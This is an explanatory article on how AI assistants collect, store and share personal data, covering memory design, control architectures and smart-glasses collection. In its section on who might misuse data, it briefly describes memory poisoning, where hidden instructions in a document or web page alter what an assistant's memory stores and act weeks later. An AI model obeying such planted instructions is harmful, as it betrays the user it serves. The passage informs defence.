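# Centralised and distributed control of personal data for AI assistants

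## What an assistant knows about its user, and where that knowledge goes

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks requested in ordinary language, such as answering questions, drafting mail or booking appointments. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations.

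An assistant needs facts about a person to act for them, and current products draw these facts from many places. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources. Google's Gemini can connect to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and the user chooses which apps to link (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). All of this data is stored on some machine, and someone can read, copy or erase it. That might be the company behind the assistant, a set of separate services, or the user. Designs for handling personal data differ mainly in how they divide this control.

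### How an assistant remembers

An assistant is built around a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and conversation does not change them. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, distinguish three things that people group together as "memory": what the model learned in training, the text it can read during the current exchange, and what the surrounding application keeps for later. Only the first is in the weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes the same point about agents that rely on retrieval, which start each session with the same weights no matter how many notes are stored outside them.

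Within one conversation, the application sends the model each new message together with the earlier ones, or a summary of them. This combined text is the prompt, and the context window is the most text a model can process at once. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) compares the short-term record of a conversation to sticky notes and longer-term storage to a filing cabinet. In the strict sense, assistant memory is the longer-term storage, which holds records that an assistant retrieves and adds to its prompt in later conversations.

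*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the most common way of finding the right record. When the application saves a record, a separate model converts its text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts each new request in the same way and looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a request's embedding q and a memory's embedding m is the cosine similarity, (q · m) / (|q| |m|), which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. The software then pastes the original text of the few best matches into the prompt. If a user asks where to have dinner, this search can retrieve a months-old note about a gluten allergy, even though the request never mentioned gluten.

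Some systems keep a running plain-text summary of the user and copy it into the prompt instead of running a search. ChatGPT has moved towards this approach. Its first memory feature, in April 2024, was a list of facts that the model noted down during a chat, whether or not the user asked it to. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that synthesises many past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version of this process that became the main memory system in June 2026.

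An assistant with a bigger context window still needs an outside store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a window does not persist between sessions, cannot pick out the relevant lines from months of history, and cannot delete a record or restrict access to it. Long prompts also require a lot of computation, which grows with the square of their length.

An assistant's knowledge of its user is mostly stored in something like an ordinary database, which people can search, correct, copy, subpoena or steal. An important exception is that traces of this knowledge could end up in a later model's weights. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when the user leaves the relevant setting on.

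### The five stages of the data lifecycle

*Data Processing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes the complete data life cycle in ten terms, from collection through retention, transformation and disclosure to disposal. Five stages are enough to describe how an assistant handles data.

Collection is when data enters the system, such as when a microphone records, a user types, or software fetches a message from another service. Storage is keeping data between uses, in logs and backups as well as the main copy. Processing is any computation on the data, from transcribing speech to composing an answer. Sharing is passing data to a party that did not already have it. Deletion is making every copy of the data permanently unavailable.

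The stages form a loop, because processing produces new records that go back into storage. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions for *Always-On Agents*, and found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving that information than to governing it, repairing it or giving it up.

### Raw and derived data

Raw data is what the user or a device supplies, such as messages, recordings and photographs. Derived data is what a system makes from raw data, such as summaries, inferred facts and embeddings. An assistant's memory can easily contain more derived data than raw data, because the model writes the entries.

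*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved ChatGPT memories from 80 volunteers who had requested their own records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Only 4% of the entries followed a message with an explicit cue such as "remember" or "save"; the system had started the other 96% itself. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same share, 95%, in 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched for trigger words, so they would have missed requests phrased unusually, but far too few to change the conclusion that the system starts most entries itself.

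Dash and colleagues describe 84% of these entries as directly grounded in what users had said. That figure is based on word overlap with a user's whole history, including earlier memories; the overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. A language model that graded each entry against the full history rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the saved memory read "User likes Nirvana." That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference from a question about a symptom can record the user as having an illness. Zaman and Hoque show passing complaints being saved as lasting traits, including an entry that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough".

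Zaman and Hoque's own counts do not support their further claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. Entries at high or extreme privacy risk made up 3.6% of both memories and conversations. Active symptoms accounted for 16% of the conversations that disclosed health information but only 4% of the memories that did. Most health-related memories held background such as age or occupation. The stronger complaint is that memory makes facts permanent and gathers them into one short profile, when they were once scattered over hundreds of chats.

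An attacker can recover some texts word for word from their embeddings, which companies sometimes store instead of text in the belief that nobody can read them. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests an attack by someone who holds a stolen embedding and can query the model that produced it. One program guesses the original text, and a second compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and revises the guess, up to five times. With a current OpenAI embedding model, the attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones word for word, ignoring capitals. The prompts were only 60–80 characters long, and stock phrasing may have made the health questions easier, so these rates are weak evidence about long clinical notes. A one-line memory entry is about that length, though, so stored embeddings need the same protection as the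 text they were made from.

### One request, followed through

A person has a phone, smart glasses and a laptop, and uses an assistant that runs on its provider's servers. On Monday the glasses record a conversation in which a friend recommends a chest clinic and mentions her asthma. On Wednesday the person types a request on the laptop for the assistant to book a visit to "the clinic my friend mentioned" about a cough. The assistant has to find the clinic's name in the recorded conversation, free hours in the calendar, a doctor's referral in the person's email, and current medicines in the health history on the phone.

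Products with these features already exist. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group EFF, covers transcription tools and agents that work across a whole device. CNN's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* describes a trial of the listening feature. The table shows the request at each stage.

| Stage | Copies of existing data | Newly derived data |
|---|---|---|
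| Collection | Audio from the glasses; the typed request; calendar entries, referral letter and health records fetched from their services | Transcript of the conversation; labels for speaker, time and place |
| Storage | Audio and transcript on the phone and in its backup; chat log at the provider; cached mail and calendar entries; access credentials for each service | Embeddings of the transcript, mail and chat; a saved memory such as "User has a persistent cough" |
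| Processing | The prompt, with all retrieved passages, in the server's working memory; logs of each search | Summary of the health history; a guess at urgency; a draft message to the clinic; the assistant's reply |
| Sharing | Name, date of birth, phone number and referral letter, now at the clinic | The stated reason for the visit; a confirmation mail; a calendar entry that relatives may see |
| Deletion | Remnants in backups and in the clinic's files | Memories, summaries and embeddings that outlast the chat; a log of the deletion |

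Information about the friend's asthma is in the recording, the transcript, the backup and the embeddings, though she never used the assistant and had no part in the request. The credentials are also easy to overlook. Ding and colleagues warn that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire, so a two-minute task may leave a mailbox accessible for months.

Protecting one row of the table does little to protect the others. An enclave, a part of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory, can shield the prompt during processing, but the clinic still has its copy. Deleting the chat does not necessarily delete a memory that the system derived from it.

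### Better help and a larger target

The title of Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) states one side of the trade-off. OpenAI illustrates it with a photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control under water. Without memory, the assistant gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and flash, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both the user's flash models.

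The company picked that example, and its published scores don't show how much memory helps, because they compare a newer memory system with an older one and not with an assistant that has no memory. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

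More data can also make answers worse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user back home in California asks for takeaway food and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore, because an old trip is still on file. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* notes that irrelevant records add noise to the prompt. The clinic visit needs a name, a free hour, a referral and perhaps a list of medicines. Ten years of mail would add almost nothing to the booking, yet all of it would be exposed if someone broke in. The assistant therefore needs the right few records to help, and every extra record in the store increases the possible damage. Sampson and Bogen still expect developers to seek increasingly sensitive information as they compete to personalise their products.

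### Who might misuse the data

The first danger is the assistant's provider, because in the common design it can read everything. It might use the clinic conversation for purposes the user never had in mind, such as training models or choosing advertisements. The provider's employees are a separate danger, because even if the company's policy is sound, an engineer with access to the logs might look up a former partner.

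An outside thief can get a user's data by breaking into a database or taking over the user's account. Account takeover may be worse for a particular victim, because the thief can ask the assistant for a summary of the victim's health.

Another app can misuse data by requesting more than its task requires. It can also deliver text with hidden instructions. Loomba and Leong describe how an attacker can use a malicious instruction in a document or web page to manipulate what a memory system stores. Once saved, the instruction may take effect weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

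A court can order whoever holds the data to preserve it or hand it over, and the order may override the user's wish to delete it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the company schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it must keep them longer for security or legal reasons.

Finally, people at home can learn what the assistant knows. Zaman and Hoque list shared family devices, data leaks and compromised accounts as ways for health details to get out. A partner who knows the phone's passcode can open the assistant and read about the clinic visit, and encryption on a distant server doesn't prevent this. Some household access is intentional. For example, OpenAI lets a parent or guardian manage memory controls on a linked teenager's account.

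## What "centralised" and "distributed" control mean

The risk a user faces from the provider, a thief or a court depends on who controls the data. People often describe that control as "centralised" or "distributed", but these words can also describe where the data is stored. For example, a company can spread one user's chat log across data centres on three continents and still be the only party that decides who reads it.

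*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) separates two properties that computer scientists often confuse. A system is distributed if its parts are in several locations, while decentralisation depends on how many independent centres there are. Under the paper's definition, a claim of decentralisation has to name a subject, such as stored data, and an "anchor", such as ownership or authority, which determines what counts as a centre. If a company keeps three copies of a referral letter on two of its own servers, the letter is distributed but centralised with respect to ownership, because there is only one owner.

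The same system can be called both centralised and decentralised. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them. Researchers often call this decentralised because the data stays on the devices. Szeląg and colleagues point out that every device still depends on one server, which makes the network centralised in the engineer Paul Baran's classic scheme. In *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy*, Troncoso, Danezis and colleagues (2017) also consider trust. They count a system as decentralised only if several authorities control different components and no authority has everyone's full trust.

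### Four questions about control

For an assistant's data, most of the ambiguity goes away if one asks separately where the data is stored, who holds the keys, who sets and enforces the access rules, and where computation runs.

Location is the simplest. Whoever owns the machine can switch it off or erase it, and the police can seize it.

Encrypted data can be stored in one place while the key needed to read it is kept in another. *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* (Battiston, 2023) describes personal data stores, either on a phone or in the cloud, that are encrypted with a key only the user holds. A cloud company storing this data cannot read it but can still delete it.

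Controlling access to data involves both setting rules and enforcing them. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) gives the example of a family that moves to a new state. A parent authorises the new clinic to see a child's vaccination data and nothing else, and a software layer checks each request against that permission. The parent sets the rule, but whoever runs the software could stop enforcing it. *SoK* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025), a review of AI tools that help people make privacy choices, makes a related distinction between permissions, which an operating system should enforce, and preferences, which only express what the user would like.

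Where the assistant runs matters because a language model ordinarily needs readable text. In *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, Dasgupta, Bappy and Seneviratne (2026) observe that most assistants run in corporate clouds, while stores built on Solid, an open standard for personal data stores, remain passive. If the assistant runs on its provider's servers, the store has to send it readable passages for each request. The person booking the clinic visit could therefore hold every encryption key and still disclose the referral letter to the assistant's provider.

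### Five designs

In provider-held memory, the assistant's maker stores the data and can read it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes this as the common default, with user data going to central cloud servers. With service silos, mail, health, shopping and other services each keep their own data, and the assistant queries them when needed. A user-governed store, also called a personal data store or pod, is a single collection of a person's data whose access rules the person sets, whoever hosts it.

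A device-only design stores and processes data on the user's devices. In an attested cloud, the provider's servers process data inside enclaves that the user's device checks first. The check relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software an enclave is running.

The table applies the four questions to the clinic visit.

| Design | Where the data sits | Who holds the keys | Who sets and enforces access rules | Where computation runs |
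|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held memory | Transcript, chat log and saved memory about the cough on the provider's servers | The provider | The provider does both; the user can change the settings it offers | The provider's servers |
| Service silos | Referral letter with the mail service, free hours with the calendar, medicines with the health service | Each service, for its own data | Each service; the user grants the assistant access to each one | Each service searches its own records; the assistant's server reads the results |
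| User-governed store | Letter, calendar, transcript and medicines in one collection, at home or with a host | The user or the host | The user sets them; the store's software enforces them | Beside the store, on the user's device or at the assistant's provider |
| Device-only design | Everything on the phone, laptop and glasses until the booking goes to the clinic | The user's devices | The user sets them; the operating system enforces them | The user's devices |
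| Attested cloud | On the phone, or encrypted on a server | The user's device or the enclave | The user sets permissions; the enclave's software enforces them | Enclaves in the provider's data centre |

Some cells list more than one option because each definition covers only some of the questions. "User-governed store" specifies who sets the rules and "attested cloud" specifies where computation runs, so the two can be combined, and either can include storage on a phone. The components of *Puda* (2026), a user-governed store for browsing data, can run on a local device, in a private cloud or on a nearby network server. *MemTrust* (2026) keeps encrypted memories on storage that it treats as untrusted, runs computation in enclaves, and either leaves the master keys with the user or derives them inside an enclave.

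Silos are less distributed than they look once an assistant connects them. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) warns that direct links between services multiply quickly. Linking every pair among n services takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 21 for seven services and 3,160 for the eighty that the article suggests a consumer might have. An assistant that links to each service separately needs only eighty connections, but it holds credentials for all eighty services, so one break-in could open them all. If it also saves the data it fetches, the design gradually turns into provider-held memory.

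The answer also depends on whether one counts centres per person or across a whole population. Silos divide a person's data among many companies, but each company holds data on perhaps millions of people. User-governed stores keep each person's data together and separate from other people's. In Acar and Buchegger's *Appendix to 'Unlikely Outcomes'*, a collection of researchers' emails from 2012, Buchegger argues that a configuration mistake in a decentralised system will most probably endanger one user's data, while one exploit against a central service can leak the data of millions. That advantage shrinks if most people pick the same few hosts. In EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026), a set of written answers from people who work on Solid, the panel expects most users to choose a cloud host such as a bank or an existing storage company.

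### Three hard cases

A person might keep mail, calendar and health history in a pod on a large cloud company's servers. The pod is a user-governed store as long as the person sets the access rules. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that users have control as long as no agent or platform is the only way in or out, even if they don't run the infrastructure. This is a good test of whether the user can leave, but not of whether the data is secret, because a host with the encryption keys can read everything and hand it to a court.

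The host can also narrow the user's choices. According to the EDM Association panel, some hosts allow only apps on an approved list to reach the pods. An audience member had signed up for a community pod in 2018 and lost access when the host suddenly closed in 2020. The panel replied that the free pods of that time were experiments meant for developers. The case still shows that a person who sets all the rules for their data can lose it if the owner of the machine shuts the service down.

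A different problem arises if software copies a user's encrypted health history to servers at ten companies and uses one key for all the copies. The data's location is distributed, but if the assistant's provider holds the key, this is still provider-held memory on other companies' machines. If the user holds the key, the history survives the failure of any one company but not the loss of the key. Spreading the copies also makes theft easier, because a thief with the key needs only one of them.

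A phone whose maker can install any update is the hardest of the three. The data, keys and computation are all on the phone, and the owner sets the permissions, so the design is device-only. Yet an update can replace the software that protects the keys and enforces the permissions. Szeląg and colleagues assess a system at a fixed moment, when the owner may well be in control, but the maker can change that overnight on one phone or all of them. *SoK* (2018), a review of ledgers for voting, uses the term "political centralisation" for a system in which one authority makes the decisions even though the technology is distributed.

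Refusing updates would leave security holes unrepaired. It is safer for the maker to publish each version and send everyone the same one, so that outsiders can look for hostile changes. Keeping data on the phone still protects it from an honest maker's staff and from thieves who break into the maker's servers, but it protects less well against a maker that turns hostile or obeys an order to build a special update.

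### The 2012 classification

*A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) surveyed more than a decade of attempts to move personal data away from large central services. It sorted the projects by purpose and by whether users hosted their own data or outsourced the hosting.

For commerce, health and similar uses, the self-hosted projects were personal data stores and "vendor relationship management" tools, which let customers keep their own records and negotiate access with companies. The outsourced projects were infomediaries, trusted companies that store people's data and deal with businesses for them. Self-hosted social networks were distributed, with users' computers exchanging data directly, while outsourced ones were federated, with independent servers passing messages to one another as mail servers do.

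Narayanan and colleagues called this a rough map and proposed a finer set of technical axes. One was the "locus of data hosting", which could be a remote central service, a trusted third party, a network of peers or the user's own device. The others covered open standards, open-source code and data portability. None of these axes covers who holds the encryption keys or where computation runs, so a cloud store that its host can read may get the same classification as one that only the user can decrypt. Jaap Kuipers, another contributor to the 2012 emails, suggested adding the data's legal jurisdiction and who may use its metadata.

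The 2012 paper distinguished these technical features from social values such as privacy and cost. Its main criticism was that enthusiasts for decentralisation confused the two.

### The thought experiment on absolute control

To separate hosting from privacy, Narayanan and colleagues asked what a person would have to do to keep absolute control of their data while still using social networks and personalised commerce. They began with a user who leaves Facebook and keeps the data on a virtual server rented from Amazon. This user has more control than before, but Amazon will hand over the data under a subpoena or court order.

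The user therefore needs their own device, kept on their own property. This was already a demanding requirement in 2012, when home connections were often slow at sending data, firewalls interfered with access, and few people owned an always-on device that could run web services.

A machine at home gives little control if its software secretly sends copies of the data elsewhere. The software must be open source, and certification bodies or a crowd of volunteers must audit it. Auditing makes silent automatic updates difficult, perhaps prohibitively so. The chips might also contain a backdoor, so the user needs independent grounds for trusting the hardware. The user also needs the time and skill to manage backups and security.

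Suppose the person with the cough has managed all of this, and the assistant sends the referral letter to the clinic. The clinic now has a copy, and the user has no technical means of controlling what it does with the data. Narayanan and colleagues call this problem "downstream abuse". They conclude that absolute control is impossible in practice, and that control over information is probably the wrong way to think about privacy.

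### Does control over hosting bring privacy?

The impossibility of absolute control is a weak reason to prefer a central service. Acar and Buchegger both replied that hardware backdoors threaten centralised systems too, and Buchegger said the same of downstream abuse. If the provider holds the assistant's memory, the user has to trust the provider as well as the clinic. Buchegger added that users can encrypt what they store in the cloud. If only the user has the key, this answers the worry about subpoenas to Amazon for stored data. It doesn't answer that worry when an assistant on Amazon's servers has to read the letter.

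The experiment does not show that control is the wrong idea of privacy either, since a goal can be worthwhile even if nobody fully reaches it. The recorded conversation with the friend is a better argument against that idea. A user with perfect control over the recording could send the part about her friend's asthma to the friend's employer. The friend would lose her privacy even though every machine and key worked as intended. Narayanan and colleagues understand privacy as contextual integrity, which means that information flows according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. On that view, they are right that control over hosting is not the same as privacy.

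Hosting still matters. Benjamin Greschbach, replying in the same collection as Acar and Buchegger, doubted that anyone had claimed it was enough. He wrote that most decentralised social networks treated it as one building block and claimed stronger privacy only when they combined it with encryption. FPF's *Frontiers Workshop Report 1* (2026) goes further, saying that "infrastructure decisions are privacy policy decisions". For example, whether data leaves a building depends on engineering choices that no contract can fully undo. This is compatible with the 2012 conclusion, because a provider cannot leak a recording that never reached its servers, whatever its policy, but the user and the clinic still can.

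### What smartphones and attestation have changed

In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues left open whether smartphones would become practical for hosting personal data. Many people now carry a phone that is always on and can do some of an assistant's work. Morel and colleagues cite a tool for deciding app permissions that was almost 95% accurate when it learned offline. That task is far narrower than arranging a clinic visit, so the result is weak evidence of how well a whole assistant would perform.

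The rest of the list is still difficult on phones. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) notes that keeping memory local concentrates the security risk on the user's devices. Remote copies help with backup and synchronisation, but each one needs equivalent protection. Automatic updates from the phone's maker are convenient because the owner does not have to examine them, but that is also why they conflict with the auditing requirement.

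Attestation reduces the need to own the machine, because a phone can check which program an enclave in a distant data centre is running before sending the referral letter. Someone still has to audit that program, and the user has to trust the hardware. Even *AgenTEE* (2026), which puts enclaves on users' own devices, assumes that all parties trust the chip's security hardware and firmware. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists attacks that have extracted information from enclaves through clues such as timing and memory access patterns.

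The problem of downstream abuse has changed least. The EDM Association panel conceded in 2026 that Solid cannot technically prevent a recipient from copying shared data. Solid relies instead on machine-readable agreements and on logs that could serve as evidence in a dispute. A clinic could in principle agree to open the letter only inside an enclave, but it would still need the contents for its own medical records, and a receptionist who had read them could repeat them to anyone.

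## Collection: limiting what devices and assistants take in

Nobody can leak, subpoena or misuse a recording that does not exist. Limiting collection therefore protects against the provider, the thief and the clinic, but the assistant cannot do tasks that need the missing data.

Assistants take in data in two ways, sensing and account connection. Sensing means that a device records its surroundings or its own screen through a microphone, camera or screen capture. Microsoft's Recall, for example, takes regular screenshots of a PC. Account connection means that the user lets the assistant read records that another app or service already holds. In the clinic example, the glasses sensed the friend's recommendation, while the assistant got the referral letter from the connected mail account. A microphone picks up anyone in range, but only from the moment it starts, whereas a mail connection can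 give the assistant access to years of old messages at once.

### Wake words

A wake word is a phrase, such as "Hey Meta", that a device listens for before it starts the assistant. It keeps most speech out of the provider's records, but devices sometimes detect it when nobody said it. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company stores voice recordings even when the assistant starts by accident. Its systems delete these recordings within 90 days of detecting the mistake. Meta may keep other recordings for up to a year, presumably including accidents that the systems miss. Trained reviewers listen to some stored recordings at an altered pitch. The recordings include background sound, so a friend's voice could be on them.

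Owners of Meta's smart glasses can switch off the wake word, "Hey Meta". They can still start the assistant from the touchpad, as Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* explains, but that takes a free hand. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) quotes an email telling owners that the assistant can use the camera unless they turn off "Hey Meta". At the same time, Meta removed the option to stop it from storing voice recordings, so owners have to delete them manually.

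Turning off the wake word does not stop all data collection. Meta (2025) states that its glasses continuously generate data about their performance, their use and the environment they operate in. This does not mean that they record sound all day.

### Transcribing on the device: the Echo

A device can also convert speech to text locally, discard the audio and send only the words. This removes the speaker's voice and the sounds in the room, though anything sensitive in the words remains.

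Amazon offered a setting of this kind, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", on some of its Echo smart speakers until 28 March 2025. Since then, all voice commands have gone to Amazon's cloud as audio. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, the setting worked on three models, only in the United States and only in English, and Amazon said that under 0.03% of customers used it. Even with the setting on, an Echo sent audio for calls, voice messages and some home-security features, as *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature* notes.

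Low use is weak evidence that people did not want the setting, because most owners could not turn it on. The blogger who wrote that post had a compatible Echo but had never heard of the setting.

Amazon explained that its new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud. That is a good reason to send the request to the cloud, but not necessarily the audio, since a smart speaker could transcribe the request and send only the text. The blogger believed that Siri on recent iPhones already worked this way. Amazon would have a stronger case for sending audio if its model interpreted speech directly, because a transcript loses tone and hesitation.

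The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon moved the affected customers to a "don't save recordings" setting, under which it deletes the audio after processing. This limits what Amazon stores but not what its devices collect. The Conversation (2025) reported that people who choose not to save recordings also lose personalisation features. These include voice ID, by which Alexa learns a person's voice (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*).

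### How footage from smart glasses reached human reviewers

Meta's glasses show how a small gain in convenience can widen collection. When Meta introduced visual questions in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the glasses took a picture for the assistant. Late that year, Meta let the assistant work out from an ordinary question whether it needed a picture. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains that this made the feature easier to use but also meant that a misheard wake word could set off the camera. In a continuous mode called Live AI, a misheard wake word could produce a video clip.

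Meta sent some of these exchanges to contractors, who rated the answers. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported what the contractors saw. The newspapers had spoken to more than 30 employees of Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. The workers described footage that showed bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker quoted in Business Standard (2026) thought the people in such videos did not know they were recording.

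A lawsuit filed in California in March 2026 relies on these reports. Meta disputes its allegations, and no court has ruled on them. But Meta told Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, that it may review data when people use Meta AI. Human review is therefore not in doubt, but there is no public figure for how much of the footage was intimate or accidental.

Meta told Engadget that ordinary photos and videos stay on the user's device unless the user shares them (*Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*). If the user turns on cloud storage, copies go to Meta's servers, which keep them for 30 days.

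Meta ended Sama's contract within two months of the report, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees on 16 April, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. This removed the workers who had spoken out but did not change what the glasses collected. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* that in September Meta gave owners a way to opt out.

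When the "Store visual data from AI experiences" setting is off, Meta does not store the images, show them to reviewers or train on them. The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026) found only one feature, visual reminders, that Meta warns may work less well. Most owners therefore lose little by opting out, and the earlier lack of an opt-out is hard to justify on functional grounds.

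However, it doesn't cover voice recordings or images that Meta processed before the change. It also leaves out the AI's text descriptions of images. If the glasses photograph a friend holding an inhaler, Meta could discard the picture and keep a sentence describing it.

### Filters and recording lights

A source filter discards part of the data before anyone stores or uses it. It might leave a banking app out of screen captures or blur the faces in a photograph. Meta says it blurs faces and number plates before human review, but the workers in Kenya said the filter sometimes failed. Filters also remove useful details. An assistant that never sees faces cannot remind its user who recommended the clinic, and one that discards every phone number cannot call the clinic.

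A capture indicator, usually a light, shows other people that a device is recording. Meta's glasses have a small LED on the front, and according to Carleton University, the camera is meant to stop working if the wearer covers the LED. Some owners found a way around this. CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others* reported that Meta announced a fix in September 2026, and testing described in TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* confirmed that the fix worked.

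The light barely limits what the wearer can do, but a German privacy agency found it hard to see outdoors. Even a bystander who notices it cannot tell whether the picture will stay on the wearer's phone or go to a company's server.

### Account connection and the new Siri

Users control what an assistant takes from connected accounts mainly by granting or refusing permission for each source. A user might give the assistant access to their calendar but not their mailbox. In the clinic example, the assistant could then find a free hour, but the user would have to look up the referral letter and attach it themselves.

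Apple's upgraded Siri shows why developers want wider access to personal data. At a presentation in June 2026, Apple asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies and put the recipe in a draft invitation (Sullivan, 2026, *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*). Such tasks require access to mail, photos, messages and calendar entries that Apple had spent years keeping separate.

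Nobody could have known in advance which message mentioned the cookies, so Siri needed permission to search the whole history rather than a single message. Per-source permissions can keep an assistant out of a user's messages entirely, but once the user grants access, they don't limit which messages it can read. Siri also relies heavily on a separate control that limits what leaves the phone after the search.

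The advocacy group Privacy International, in *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, wants users to be able to grant and withdraw access to each source easily. Some users already object to broad requests. Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, analysed 2,909 Reddit posts about companion chatbots. Many of the complaints were about sign-up, when apps asked for identity documents or wide access that seemed excessive for a chat companion. These complaints show that people judge a request against the app's purpose. Access to a mailbox may be reasonable for an assistant arranging a clinic visit but not for a romantic chatbot. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "tracking", so the sample cannot show how common these objections are among all users.

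### What people do when they see the traffic

These controls help only if people use them, and people often misjudge what their devices collect. In a lab study by Al-Ameen and colleagues, about 30% of participants believed that their smart-home devices did not collect personal information such as names and birth dates, when the devices did. But 58% thought that a device kept their data forever, when it discarded the data after a time.

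In *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026), Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues ran a field study of how people respond to seeing their devices' traffic. Volunteers installed IoT Inspector, a program that lists how often each device in the home sends data, and to which internet domain and country. They answered one survey before seeing the report and another after at least five minutes with it. Of the 152 people who completed the first survey, only 35 completed the second.

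At the start, 15 of the 35 participants disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind when handling personal data, and 11 agreed. After seeing the report, 28 said it had confirmed most of their expectations. Khatun and colleagues treat this answer as a measure of confirmed trust, but it is a poor one, because someone who expected the worst and saw it would also agree. They later dropped the same item from their experiment because it fitted badly with the other items.

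Participants could tick connections they would like to block. Those who thought the benefits of their devices outweighed the privacy risks ticked fewer and were more likely to intend to keep using the devices. Ticking a connection did not actually block it, though, and people might choose differently if blocking one made the television stop working.

In the experiment, the researchers recruited 132 American adults online and showed each one an invented report, presented as real, about a smart speaker, television or camera the person owned. They revealed the deception afterwards. Everyone saw the same traffic to the manufacturer, including 842 kilobytes of uploads. One group saw 90 kilobytes going to advertising companies, and the other saw 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much.

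This large difference had surprisingly little effect on people's responses. In the high-advertising group, 39 of the 65 people who answered an open question said that the report matched their expectations, compared with 38 of 65 in the low-advertising group. Twelve people in the high-advertising group expressed distrust, compared with 7 in the other. The volume of advertising traffic had no significant overall effect on satisfaction or on concern about data collection, although a comparison of groups this size could easily miss a small effect. People's concern before they saw the report was the best predictor of whether they wanted to block traffic.

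Participants who expected the data sharing did not necessarily approve of it. Eleven people in the high-advertising group and four in the other described it as normal or unavoidable, and one wrote that "all smart devices are using and abusing our data". A traffic report may therefore help people who already want to limit collection but is unlikely to motivate those who have given up, whereas protective default settings would apply to both.

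### People who never chose the assistant

The user holds all of these controls, but much of what an assistant collects is about other people. The glasses can capture the friend with asthma as a bystander. If she and the user have exchanged messages, a connected message history also includes the ones she sent. Privacy International warns that data about other people may leave the user's phone when an assistant needs a company's servers.

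*People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) describes various methods bystanders have used to protect themselves, not all of which work. On 31 August 2026, the plaintiffs in the California lawsuit extended it to people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. They argue in the amended complaint that even someone who agrees to a recording has not agreed to have it stored and inspected by workers overseas, because Meta never told them about either. Whatever the court decides, this is a sound objection to treating the LED as a request for consent, since the light shows only that the camera is on and not what will happen to the recording.

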